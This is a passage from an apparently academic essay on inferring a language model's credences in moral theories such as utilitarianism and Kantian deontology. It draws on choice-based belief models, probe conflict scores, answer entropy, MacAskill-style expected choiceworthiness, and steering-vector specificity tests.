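Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by checking a model's answers mainly against each other. They tested nine models on three kinds of factual question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome. They used 500 cases of each kind and gave each model 16 prompts per case.

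The model had to give a probability as a number in one prompt, pick a likelihood from a list in two, and make a decision in the other 13. One of these 13 was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 also gave a basis for deciding when to act, which was a probability threshold, how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, or the payoffs of a bet. For example, an expected-value maximiser should make the same decisions with a threshold of one third, with a missed case that is twice as bad as a false alarm, and with a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1.

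The statistical model assumes that each case has a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the language model's degree of belief. Writing logit(p) for the log-odds of p, the probability of saying yes to decision j is given by

logit Pr(yes to j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0.

Each prompt has its own α_j and β_j, which stay the same from case to case. Because β_j is positive, a higher z makes a yes more likely. If α_j is 2.77 and β_j is 4, the model answers yes 6 per cent of the time when z is 0.20, half the time when z is one third, and 94 per cent of the time when z is 0.50. The rule that choice frequencies equal credences is the special case where α_j is 0 and β_j is 1.

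After estimating these curves on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new cases. They inferred z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the same in reverse. If the answers had no common source, one group would predict the other poorly.

For highly capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made no detectable difference, which is decent evidence that one number was enough. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even for a framing and a subject left out of the curve fitting.

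Asking for a probability also worked well. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of a z inferred from all the other available answers. This sets a demanding standard for probes, because if a probe predicts a model's choices less well than the model's stated probability does, it is hard to see why we should treat the probe as the better measure of belief.

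The scale of z is less secure than its ordering. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the stated probability equals z on average. Without that assumption, one could add a constant to every logit(z), or double them all, and adjust the α_j and β_j to give almost exactly the same predictions. Instructed thresholds help with the doubling, but they help with the constant only if the model applies them exactly. Weaker models did not, and often needed a higher z before they would take an action that the prompt described as a bet. Choices therefore don't rule out a shift or a stretch in the scale, the same two distortions that base rates and penalties on large weights produce in a probe.

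### When two moral probes disagree

Smolin and Wilder did not study moral theories or hidden states. The nearest moral evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who asked whether a model's choices are less consistent when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. If the two probe probabilities are p_d and p_u, their conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|.

The c terms measure how far each probe's output is from 0.5. Outputs of 0.10 and 0.90 give a score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while outputs of 0.30 and 0.70 give 0.16. The score is high only when the probes disagree and both outputs are far from 0.5.

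The researchers sampled scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and had the model answer each one 10 times at a temperature of 1.2, which makes answers more varied than usual. They measured inconsistency by the entropy of the answers, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of responses that gave answer i. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, a nine-to-one split has 0.47 and a five-to-five split has 1.

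| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

The correlations are similar in all three models, which is encouraging, but they are modest. Conflict accounts for roughly 8 to 13 per cent of the variation in entropy, and leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate a correlation. In Llama, 29 of the 62 scenarios had no conflict and no variation in the answers. Retraining the probes on resampled data also changed much of the low-conflict group.

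Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty. A long or ambiguous scenario might push the two probes in different directions and also make the model's answers vary, even if neither effect influences the other. If difficulty correlates at 0.6 with both conflict and entropy, and nothing else connects them, conflict and entropy will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, almost exactly the figure for Mistral. Xu and colleagues suggest controlling for how predictable the text is to the model and how narrowly the model prefers one answer. Human disagreement could provide a more independent measure of difficulty. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) have collected 1,618 real dilemmas, each with a distribution of human judgements, although dilemmas that divide people need not be difficult for a model.

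Even a perfect control for difficulty would not fix the conflict score, because the utilitarianism probe's output depends on which option is the pleasant one. Suppose that probe gives 0.95 and the deontology probe gives 0.05, for a conflict score of 0.81. If swapping the options lowers the utilitarianism probe's output to 0.05 and leaves the deontology probe's output unchanged, the measured conflict disappears even though nothing of moral interest has changed.

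The correlation also doesn't test behavioural calibration, because the conflict score doesn't include credences. A convinced utilitarian can see clearly that Kant would forbid an act that utilitarianism requires, and still choose that act every time. Someone with equal credence in both theories might choose just as consistently if one theory had far more at stake. To test calibration, Xu and colleagues would have had to check whether a higher output from the utilitarianism probe made the model more likely to choose what utilitarianism favours.

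### Entropy over answers

Other researchers measure moral belief or uncertainty from a model's answers instead of its hidden states. In an influential early example, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. It has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly preferable, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They asked each question in six forms, sampled several responses to each form and counted how often the model chose each action. Most models followed common sense in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, but most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models were confident in both.

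Scherrer and colleagues saw that the overall entropy can be misleading. Suppose a model always chooses to tell the white lie when the question has one form and never does when it has another. Averaged over the two forms, its answers split evenly and the entropy is at its maximum, even though its answers to each form never vary. They therefore also report how consistent the answers are across forms and how uncertain they are within each form.

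Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, used entropy to measure what they call moral uncertainty. They gave 32 open models scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Confidence varied more between models than between the nine moral dimensions they tested, such as age or the number of lives. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, and Llama models tended not to be.

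The researchers then switched on dropout, which randomly disables part of the model's attention while it answers. Total entropy rose, and in 24 of the 32 models the higher dropout rate brought the pattern of choices closer to that of human respondents. But total entropy is calculated from the average answer across all scenarios, so a model that is certain of "1" in half the scenarios and certain of "2" in the other half has the maximum total entropy of 1 bit, even though it isn't uncertain about any of them. The average entropy within scenarios, which would measure uncertainty about particular cases, hardly changed. Whichever entropy is used, random interference is not a reason to change a credence in a moral theory such as Kant's.

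Entropy over answers can be higher or lower than uncertainty over theories. Someone with credences of 0.50 in utilitarianism and 0.50 in Kantian deontology is about as uncertain between them as possible, yet she will say without hesitation that it is wrong to torture someone for amusement, because both theories condemn it. A convinced utilitarian who can rescue only one of two strangers, with equal benefit either way, may as well toss a coin. If she does, her answers have maximum entropy even though she is certain of her theory.

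The format of the question also matters. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asks whether models show so little hesitation over moral dilemmas partly because researchers give them no way to express it, and adds the option of flipping a coin. The reasons models state can also depend on when they give them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* that, across more than 600 trolley problems, models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding and mostly consequentialist ones when they explained a decision afterwards. Being asked for reasons later is no evidence for consequentialism, so a model's credence in it should not change with the order.

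### An experiment on moral theories

No published study seems to infer a language model's credence in a moral theory from its choices and then compare the result with a probe. Some recent work comes close to one half of this task. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether a model's moral choices are consistent enough to fit some utility function, and finds at least one model from each provider that passes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures how much individual components of 14 models affect the gap between the models' judgements of paired acts, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. That gap is between verdicts on acts, and utilitarians and Kantians often share those verdicts.

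In Smolin and Wilder's study, the belief differs from case to case because some patients are more likely to be ill than others. A model's credence in act utilitarianism, however, should be the same in every dilemma, so each model would have only one credence and a probe would have nothing to rank. To adapt their method, researchers would have to make the credence vary. They could write 500 short readings, each with different arguments for or against utilitarianism, and follow every reading with the same 16 dilemmas in which utilitarianism and Kantian deontology conflict.

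Each reading would then have its own z, and each dilemma would have its own α_j and β_j, which would account for how much is at stake in it. The researchers would fit the curves on some of the readings, then infer z for new readings from the choices in eight of the dilemmas and use it to predict the choices in the other eight. If the predictions failed, the choices would not reflect a single number that a probe could match. This design also deals with much of the difficulty problem in Xu and colleagues' study, because it compares choices in the same dilemma after different readings.

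If the predictions succeeded, the researchers would then test a truth probe trained on non-moral facts, as in the coherence test. They would apply it to "Act utilitarianism is true" immediately after each held-out reading and check whether it ranked the readings in the same order as z. The dilemmas should follow the same text, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred belief can change with the reasoning it writes. The researchers should also ask the model for its credence directly and check whether the probe predicts the choices better than the model's answer does.

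The probe and the choices could still correlate highly even if the probe doesn't measure credence. Readings that favour utilitarianism might shift the choices because the model adopts that framework for the task, as models did when Huang and colleagues told them to reason from one framework. The same readings might shift the probe because they sound approving. Some readings should therefore give bad arguments for utilitarianism, and others should give good arguments for it in a hostile tone. A credence should follow the quality of the arguments, at least roughly. If the probe followed the tone while the choices followed the arguments, the probe would be measuring something other than credence.

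At best, these choices would show whether the probe ranks the readings correctly and whether it gets the relative sizes of the gaps between them right. Converting a reading into a credence of 0.70 also requires an assumption about the stakes under each theory. Researchers could tell the model to treat breaking a promise as, say, twice as bad on the Kantian view as the lost welfare is on the utilitarian one, then vary that ratio until the model's choice changes. But they would then be supplying the common scale that philosophers dispute, and a model that ignored the instruction would appear to have a different credence from its actual one.

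A mismatch between the probe and z would be hard to interpret, because the probe or the assumed curves might be wrong, or the model might state one view and act on another. An interpretationist would normally favour z on the basis of the choices. A close match would be more informative, but z still might not be a credence. A follower of Ross could make the same choices by giving welfare more weight after some readings than after others.

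## Telling credence in a theory from the moral weight a model gives it

A follower of Ross who has no doubts about morality can make the same choices as someone who has no idea whether Bentham or Kant was right. A probe that predicts such choices could therefore be measuring either a moral weight or a credence. To tell which, researchers need a behaviour that would differ between the two people.

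### One ratio, many credences

In symbols, the expected choiceworthiness of an act a is

EC(a) = Σ_i C(T_i) × CW_i(a),

where C(T_i) is the agent's credence in theory T_i and CW_i(a) is how choiceworthy the act is according to that theory. In the promise case, the 1 unit at stake under utilitarianism and the 5 under Kantian deontology were already in a common unit. Suppose instead that each theory has its own. An act would produce g units of welfare and violate a duty of size d, and the alternative is to do nothing. Let k be the factor that converts Kantian units into utilitarian ones. For an agent with credence c in utilitarianism and 1 − c in the Kantian view,

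EC(act) = c × g − (1 − c) × k × d.

Doing nothing scores 0, so she is indifferent when

g / d = (1 − c)k / c.

We can find this ratio by varying the stakes, but we cannot work out both c and k from it. A credence of 0.50 with k = 1 gives a ratio of 1. A credence of 0.20 with k = 0.25 gives the same ratio, since 0.80 × 0.25 / 0.20 = 1, and so does a credence of 0.80 with k = 4, since 0.20 × 4 / 0.80 = 1. The agent with a credence of 0.20 thinks the Kantians are probably right but that violating a duty is a small matter. The agent with a credence of 0.80 is fairly confident of utilitarianism but thinks that, if she is wrong, violating a duty is terrible. Both break a promise whenever the welfare gained exceeds the duty violated.

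A pluralist who is certain that welfare and duty both matter, and who weights them equally, also has a ratio of 1. Testing more dilemmas would not distinguish her from the uncertain agent. If her weight on welfare is w = c / (c + (1 − c)k) and the rest is on duty, her score for every act is a fixed multiple of the uncertain agent's expected choiceworthiness, so they rank all acts, and all gambles between acts, in the same order.

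*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example of the match. Abel, a consequentialist, is unsure whether value lies in pleasure, in artistic and scientific achievement, or in both.

| Act | Only pleasure has value | Only achievement has value | Both have value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much pleasure | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Much achievement | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Some of each | 50 | 100 | 150 |

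If Abel split his credence equally between the two views on which only one thing has value, the acts' expected scores would be 50, 100 and 75. Those are half the scores he would give them if he were certain that both things had value.

An error in k causes an error in the inferred credence. An observer who assumes that k is 1 when it is 4 will read a credence of 0.80 as 0.50, because the log-odds are off by ln 4, or about 1.39. Smolin and Wilder's fits to choices left this same constant shift undetermined.

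### Whether the scale is a fact about the agent

Savage's theorem gives an agent a unique credence function, but only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined what happens when that assumption fails, which economists call state-dependent utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting four ice creams if it rains tomorrow and one if it is dry. She may have a credence of 0.20 in rain and enjoy ice cream equally in any weather, or she may have a credence of 0.50 and enjoy ice cream a quarter as much in the rain. Either would explain her indifference, because her choices depend only on the product of how likely a state is and how much the prize is worth to her in it.

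An observer measuring someone's credences about the weather can look for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the state, and money often comes close. When the credences are about moral theories, the state is which theory is true, and an act's value depends on that. A prize equally valuable under utilitarianism and Kantian deontology would determine k, but nobody could recognise one without already knowing how to compare the theories.

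Some philosophers think there is no fact about how one moral theory's units compare with another's. A theory may say that the difference in value between two acts is three times the difference between two others, but doubling all its numbers preserves every such comparison, so the choice of unit looks arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people sometimes do have a common unit. For example, a man called Abel has no doubt about how pleasure and achievement would trade off if both had value, and he thinks a unit of pleasure is worth the same whether or not achievement also counts. It seems reasonable for him to use that exchange rate to compare the view that only pleasure has value with the view that only achievement does. A woman called Beth, by contrast, thinks the two would be impossible to compare if both had value, and it would be strange to insist that she has an exchange rate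 anyway.

If this is right, researchers could estimate the exchange rate k by asking a model how much welfare would outweigh a promise, supposing that both mattered in themselves. If the model's answer implied k = 1 and its choices had a ratio of 1, the matching credence would be 0.50. With the same ratio and k = 4, it would be 0.80. This inference assumes that the model uses an exchange rate as Abel does. A model that resembled Beth would have no k.

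The scale on which a theory scores acts can matter more than an agent's credence in the theory. Suppose that killing someone scores −1,000 and letting someone die scores −1 under ordinary morality, while under a rival view the two are equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the rival view has two versions. Both acts might score −1,000, because letting die is far worse than people suppose, or both might score −1, because killing is far less bad. Take an agent with credence 0.50 in ordinary morality and 0.50 in one version of the rival, and assume that the badness of deaths adds up. If the rival's scores are −1,000, killing has an expected score of −1,000 and letting die has −500.5, so she should kill one person to save two. If they are −1, killing has −500.5 and letting die has −1, so she should kill only to save at least 501. Her credences are 0.50 in both cases, so a probe that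 measured only those credences could not distinguish the cases, even if it was accurate.

The versions also differ in ways that don't show up in choices. Someone who came to think that letting someone die is as bad as she had always thought killing was might be horrified by the deaths she had failed to prevent. If she decided instead that killing is only as bad as she had always thought letting someone die was, she might blame killers less. MacAskill and colleagues think such differences help to make sense of the idea that one theory can have higher stakes than another with the same structure.

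An account of credence based only on choices can't distinguish an agent with a credence of 0.20 and a k of 0.25 from one with a credence of 0.80 and a k of 4. *Realism and representations in decision theory* considers several families of representations that determine the same preferences, including those with state-dependent utilities, and holds that not all of them are psychologically equivalent. If so, evidence from inside the agent could help decide between descriptions that choices can't separate, and a probe might supply that evidence. But fit with choices alone couldn't validate the probe's number, because the rival descriptions fit the choices equally well.

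### Agents that follow their favourite theory

One alternative to maximising expected choiceworthiness does not need a common scale. In *In defence of my favourite theory*, Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argue that a morally conscientious agent chooses, roughly, an option that the most credible moral theory permits. They claim that this rule gives consistent choices over time. They argue that its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way of comparing theories or are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave a person worse off overall.

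If a model followed this rule, its choices would not depend on k and would reveal little about c. With two theories, a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism would lead to the same act as a credence of 0.99 in every dilemma where the theories disagree, whatever the stakes. An observer would learn only that utilitarianism ranked first. In Gustafsson and Torpman's full version of the rule, the agent turns to the next most credible theory when her favourite permits every option. Those cases could reveal the order of the remaining theories, but not how far apart the model's credences in them are.

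A theory can also rank first with very low credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her credence in prioritarianism is spread over 98 versions, at about 0.01 each. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a case where they disagree, and these versions do disagree in rare cases. So on their view utilitarianism is Tracy's favourite theory, and she acts on it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism oppose it. An observer who saw only utilitarian choices might well guess that her credence in utilitarianism was near 1.

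MacAskill and colleagues take this as an objection to the rule, and they also object that the rule forbids sensible compromises. In one example, a doctor called Susan is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Each of two options is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the best choice, but a follower of My Favourite Theory could never choose it.

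An observer could use cases like Susan's to find out which rule a model follows. A model that takes the compromise, or changes its choice when only the stakes change, is not just following its favourite theory. But it may not be uncertain either, because a pluralist who gives chimpanzees half the usual weight might also compromise. The pluralist would think the compromise is right, whereas Susan is certain that it is slightly wrong and chooses it because the alternatives might be much worse. An easy way to look for this difference is to ask the model whether its chosen act is right or only the safest given its doubts, although it may have learned to talk about moral doubt from its training text without having any.

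### What moral information is worth

An uncertain agent can still learn about which moral theory is true, unlike a pluralist who is certain of her view. MacAskill and colleagues value moral information in the way that decision theorists value information about facts. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision the agent would make with the information, minus that of the decision she would make without it. The information can be an argument, an intuition or an experience, as long as it ought to change her degree of belief in some basic moral claim.

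Suppose that, on a common scale, one act is worth 10 under utilitarianism and 0 under Kantian deontology, and another is worth 0 under utilitarianism and 10 under deontology. An agent with a credence of 0.50 in each theory expects 5 from either act. If she could learn which theory was true before choosing, she would get 10, so that information is worth 5 to her. With a credence of 0.70 in utilitarianism and 0.30 in deontology, she would expect 7 without the information, so it would be worth 3. The pluralist who gives the theories equal weight also scores each act at 5, but she is already certain of the moral facts. The information is therefore worth nothing to her, even though she would make the same choices between the acts as the evenly divided agent.

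We can now ask whether we can also infer an agent's credence from how much she will give up. The table shows the three uncertain agents from before and the pluralist. For the uncertain agents, the second act is worth 10 in Kantian units and so 10k in utilitarian units.

| Agent | Ratio at which she is indifferent | Value of perfect information | Most welfare she would give up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
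| c = 0.20, k = 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| c = 0.50, k = 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| c = 0.80, k = 4 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Certain pluralist, equal weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The values of 2, 5 and 8 differ, but an observer sees only what each agent gives up for the information. If an agent gives up welfare, that counts as a loss only if utilitarianism is true. For the agent with a credence of 0.20, each unit of welfare given up is an expected loss of 0.20, so she will give up to 10 units for information worth 2. The other two uncertain agents will also give up to 10. The same would happen with any plan to gather evidence and act on the result, because its expected choiceworthiness always contains credence multiplied by scale. An observer can therefore use the amount given up to distinguish an uncertain agent from a certain pluralist, but not to distinguish a credence of 0.20 from one of 0.80.

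A forecast could do better, since it need not depend on what is at stake. Suppose an agent with credence c in utilitarianism thinks that careful study would reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whichever of the two theories is true. The agent's probability that the study favours utilitarianism is then 0.90c + 0.10(1 − c), which is 0.26, 0.50 or 0.74 for the three uncertain agents. Researchers could ask a language model for such a forecast and compare it with a probe's output. But the forecast would be a reported probability, so the usual doubts about whether a model's reports express its own confidence would apply.

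Someone who gives something up for moral information is uncertain, but not necessarily about which theory is true. A follower of Ross might be sure that welfare and promises both matter but not know how much weight each has. If she gives equal credence to a welfare weight of 0.90 and one of 0.10, she expects 5 from either act now and 9 once she knows the weight. The information is worth 4 to her, close to the 5 it was worth to someone torn between Bentham and Kant. To distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, an experimenter would have to offer information that bears on only one of them, such as an argument about how strong promises are that assumes they matter in themselves.

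Refusing to pay for moral information does not show certainty either. MacAskill and colleagues describe the head of a foundation with $10 million to give either to malaria prevention or to campaigns for cage-free eggs. She is 99 per cent certain that better conditions for hens have no moral value, but if they do, the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as malaria prevention. Perfect information about hens would be worth $3.7 million to her, even though she is nearly certain of the answer. But philosophical argument is fallible. If she thought it reached the right answer 90 per cent of the time, consulting it would be worth about $2.3 million, and at 75 per cent only about $0.3 million. At 70 per cent it would be worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever the philosophers concluded. She would then refuse to pay for it, although she would be just as uncertain about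 hens as before.

An experiment could put a language model in charge of a simulated clinic and let it read a philosophical essay before acting, with a delay that harms patients. Developers often train models to gather information before they act, so the experimenter should also offer an essay on an unrelated subject with the same delay. If the model accepted equal delays for both essays, its choices would be little evidence of moral uncertainty. The experimenter should also vary whether the two theories recommend the same act. An uncertain agent should accept the delay when an argument could change her choice, but not when the theories agree, whereas a model with a habit of consulting philosophy in moral cases would accept it either way.

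### Arguments and stakes

Researchers can give a model an argument for a moral theory and see how the probe's activation changes. A credence should respond to the argument, but not to how much is at stake if the theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with the physicist Edward Teller's worry, before the first atomic test, that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. The size of the possible loss was a reason to take the hypothesis seriously when deciding whether to run the test, but it did not make the hypothesis more or less likely.

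A moral theory can matter more to a decision without becoming more credible. Total utilitarianism counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, while a narrower version counts only people who already exist. MacAskill and colleagues compare some 7 billion existing people with an expected future population of at least tens of trillions. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness and learns that the future population could be this large should act on total utilitarianism more often, but she has no new reason to believe it. If a model read the same figures and a probe's output for total utilitarianism rose, the probe would probably be measuring how strongly the theory bears on the decision.

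A harder test is to compare the effects of different arguments. An agent with c = 0.50 and k = 1 has a ratio of 1. If an argument doubles the odds on utilitarianism, her credence rises to about 0.67 and the ratio falls to 0.50. Suppose a different argument convinces her that violating a duty, if duties matter at all, is only half as bad as she thought. Her credence stays at 0.50, but k halves, so the ratio again falls to 0.50. She makes the same choices after either argument. The reading from a probe that measured her credence would rise only after the argument for utilitarianism, while the reading from a probe for the relative pull of welfare would rise after both.

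This test could provide evidence that choices cannot, because the choices are held the same and any difference in the probe's output must have another cause. It needs arguments that change either the model's credence in a theory or the moral weight it gives that theory, but not both, and real moral arguments rarely do this. An essay that makes broken promises seem trivial may also make Kant's theory seem less plausible. Researchers could partly check for this by asking the model separately how likely the theory is and how serious a violation would be if it were true, then keeping only the essays that change just one answer. A language model may represent the two separately, since it learns from text in which people say both how sure they are and how much something matters. But if the probe and the model's answers depended on the same mistaken representation, their agreement would be little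 evidence that either was right.

### Agents with credences written into them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built agents whose credences are set by the designer, so nobody has to infer them. In the simplest design, the reward for an action is its expected choiceworthiness. This design runs into the scale problem. If the designer recorded one theory's scores in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second theory's numbers would be a million times larger and would dominate the expected choiceworthiness.

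Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology share a scale, so they tried a method called Nash voting. A separate learner represents each theory and casts votes from a budget, and the votes count in proportion to the theory's credence. They tested this on a simulated trolley problem, where the agent can redirect a runaway trolley from X people towards one bystander. Redirecting scores −1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. Each learner used its whole budget on its preferred act, so the theory with the higher credence won however large X was. With two theories and a single decision, the agent therefore acted as My Favourite Theory recommends, and nobody could have told from its choices whether the designer had set the higher credence to 0.51 or 0.99.

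The other method, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by their typical spread before weighting them by credence. An agent using it redirected the trolley more readily as X grew. In a version with three options, when the two credences were similar, it also chose a compromise that was neither theory's first choice, which the Nash voters almost never did.

But under variance voting, adding an act that neither theory ever favours can change the agent's choice. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" act, with scores of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, the agent often stopped redirecting the trolley. In a simplified calculation for a single decision with X = 5, the agent redirects without the doomsday act whenever its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.50. Adding the act increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that the credence has to be above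 about 0.89. An agent whose credence stayed at 0.70 would therefore stop redirecting, and an observer who assumed a fixed scale would wrongly conclude that it had lost confidence in utilitarianism.

As long as the spreads stay constant, this agent is equivalent to one that maximises a single reward in which each theory has the weight w_i = C_i / σ_i, where σ_i is the spread of its scores. This weight combines credence and scale in one number, as the uncertain agent's ratio does. C_i is known separately only because the designer can change it while keeping everything else fixed. Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents that take the credences as an input, over a wide range of values, so that a designer can change them later without retraining and see which choices change. A language model has no such input, and the closest researchers can come to changing its credences in this way is to steer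 along a probe's direction.

Even in these agents, C_i has only some of the features of a credence. It affects choice in a known way, but the agent would act the same if a programmer renamed the parameter "moral weight". The designer sets C_i from their own opinion or a survey, and Ecoffet and Lehman leave it to future research to work out how an agent might revise it from experience. Because arguments can't change C_i, moral information has no value to the agent, just as it has none for a pluralist who is certain of her weights.

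## What happens to choices when the activation is changed

Steering a language model along a probe's direction is harder to interpret than changing the credences in Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, because researchers don't know beforehand what the direction represents. They have to infer this from the changes that steering produces.

### What raising a credence should do

Suppose a model has credences of 0.30 in act utilitarianism, 0.42 in Kantian deontology and 0.28 in Ross's theory, and steering raises the credence in utilitarianism to 0.60. If the steering gives the model no reason to prefer Kant to Ross, the other two credences should fall in proportion, to 0.24 and 0.16. The model should become more willing to break a promise to help a stranger, because the theories disagree about that, but remain just as unwilling to torture someone for amusement. Adding a larger multiple of the steering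 vector should have a larger effect, at least until the model stops writing sensible text.

If steering changed something other than a credence, the effects would form a different pattern.

| What steering changes | Acts the theories disagree about | Acts they all condemn | Stated confidence in Kant's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in utilitarianism | More approval of acts that increase welfare | No change | Falls |
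| Moral weight of welfare | More approval of acts that increase welfare | No change | No change |
| The framework the model is applying for the task | More approval of acts that increase welfare | No change | Depends on whether the model answers in role |
| General willingness to approve | More approval of every act | More approval | No change |

We can also predict how far choices should move. An agent divided between utilitarianism and Kantian deontology is indifferent when the ratio of welfare gained to duty violated equals (1 − c)k/c, where c is her credence in utilitarianism and k converts Kantian units into utilitarian ones. At c = 0.30 the ratio is 2.33k, and at c = 0.60 it is 0.67k. Raising her credence from 0.30 to 0.60 therefore cuts the ratio by a factor of 3.5, whatever k is. The odds on utilitarianism rise by the same factor, from 3/7 to 3/2. In general,

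ratio before / ratio after = odds after / odds before.

So researchers who did not know k could still learn how much steering had changed a model's odds. They would not learn the credence itself, since a rise from 0.60 to 0.84 also multiplies the odds by 3.5. They would have to assume that steering had not changed k, because a fall in k changes choices in the same way.

The model's forecast of what careful study would conclude could help distinguish a rise in its credence in utilitarianism from a fall in k. Suppose the model assigns a 90 per cent probability to such study identifying the right theory. If its credence rises from 0.30 to 0.60, its probability that the study will favour utilitarianism should rise from 0.34 to 0.58. A change in k alone should not affect the forecast.

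The same reasoning gives a partial test of a probe's scale. If the projection equals the model's log-odds, steering that raises the projection by ln 3.5 (about 1.25) should cut the ratio by a factor of 3.5. If the ratio falls by a factor of only 1.87 (the square root of 3.5), the projection changes twice as much as the log-odds. The test cannot detect a constant shift in the projection, and it assumes that the model's later layers respond to the added vector as they would to a natural change of the same size.

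### Comparing a vector with its rival

Suppose a researcher adds a "Kantian" vector to a model's hidden states and its answers become more Kantian, while random vectors of the same length have little effect. The vector might have made the model reason more like Kant, or it might have made the model discuss ethical principles of every kind, including Kant's. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes a control that can distinguish these explanations, called the competing-target test. Researchers build a vector for a competing framework in the same way and compare the two.

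To build the vectors, they gave three models moral situations, first with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons, then with an instruction to apply either Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism. They recorded the hidden state at the last token in layer 20 of 32 and subtracted the neutral state from the state under the framework instruction. The average difference gave one vector for each framework. They also tried two other methods, one of which used the weights of a logistic probe trained to separate the two sets of states.

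They then added each vector while the model responded to new situations under the neutral instruction. A separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both frameworks. For each framework, it gave up to two points for the moral standard the answer used, two for how the answer applied that standard to the situation, and two for how well the standard supported the conclusion. An answer got no points for merely naming a framework. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1.

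If K(v) and U(v) are the Kantian and utilitarian scores of an answer written under vector v, the specificity of a pair of vectors is

½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)].

Suppose the unsteered answer scores 0.60 for Kantianism. With the Kantian vector, the answer scores 0.80 for Kantianism and 0.50 for utilitarianism. With the utilitarian vector, it scores 0.75 and 0.52. The Kantian vector appears to work when compared with the unsteered answer, because it raises the Kantian score by 0.20. But the specificity is only ½ (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.035, because the utilitarian vector made the answer almost as Kantian.

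Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at 1/12, or half a point on the scorer's six-point scale. They concluded that a pair fell short only if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1/12, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. They also measured what happened when they told the model which framework to apply, to show that their scores could register a difference between the frameworks.

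| Model | Instruction naming the framework | Framework vectors, main test | Framework vectors, twice natural size | Tone vectors, twice natural size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The "natural size" of a vector is the length of the average difference that the instruction produces. The main test used vectors a sixth to a half that long. The vectors hardly separated the frameworks, whereas instructions separated them almost completely. Every recipe and dose in this test fell below the margin in all three models.

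Some of the evidence doesn't rely on the scorer. In 5 to 33 per cent of cases, the model wrote word-for-word the same answer under the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. In one example, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo chose the policy under both vectors and gave nearly identical reasons about fairness and due process, which scored 0.83 for Kant each time. When told to apply Kantian deontology, it argued that nobody could will falsifying evidence as a universal law, and the answer scored 1.00 for Kant and 0.00 for utilitarianism.

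### What the two vectors have in common

We can split the vectors into a part s that they share and a part d that separates them:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d.

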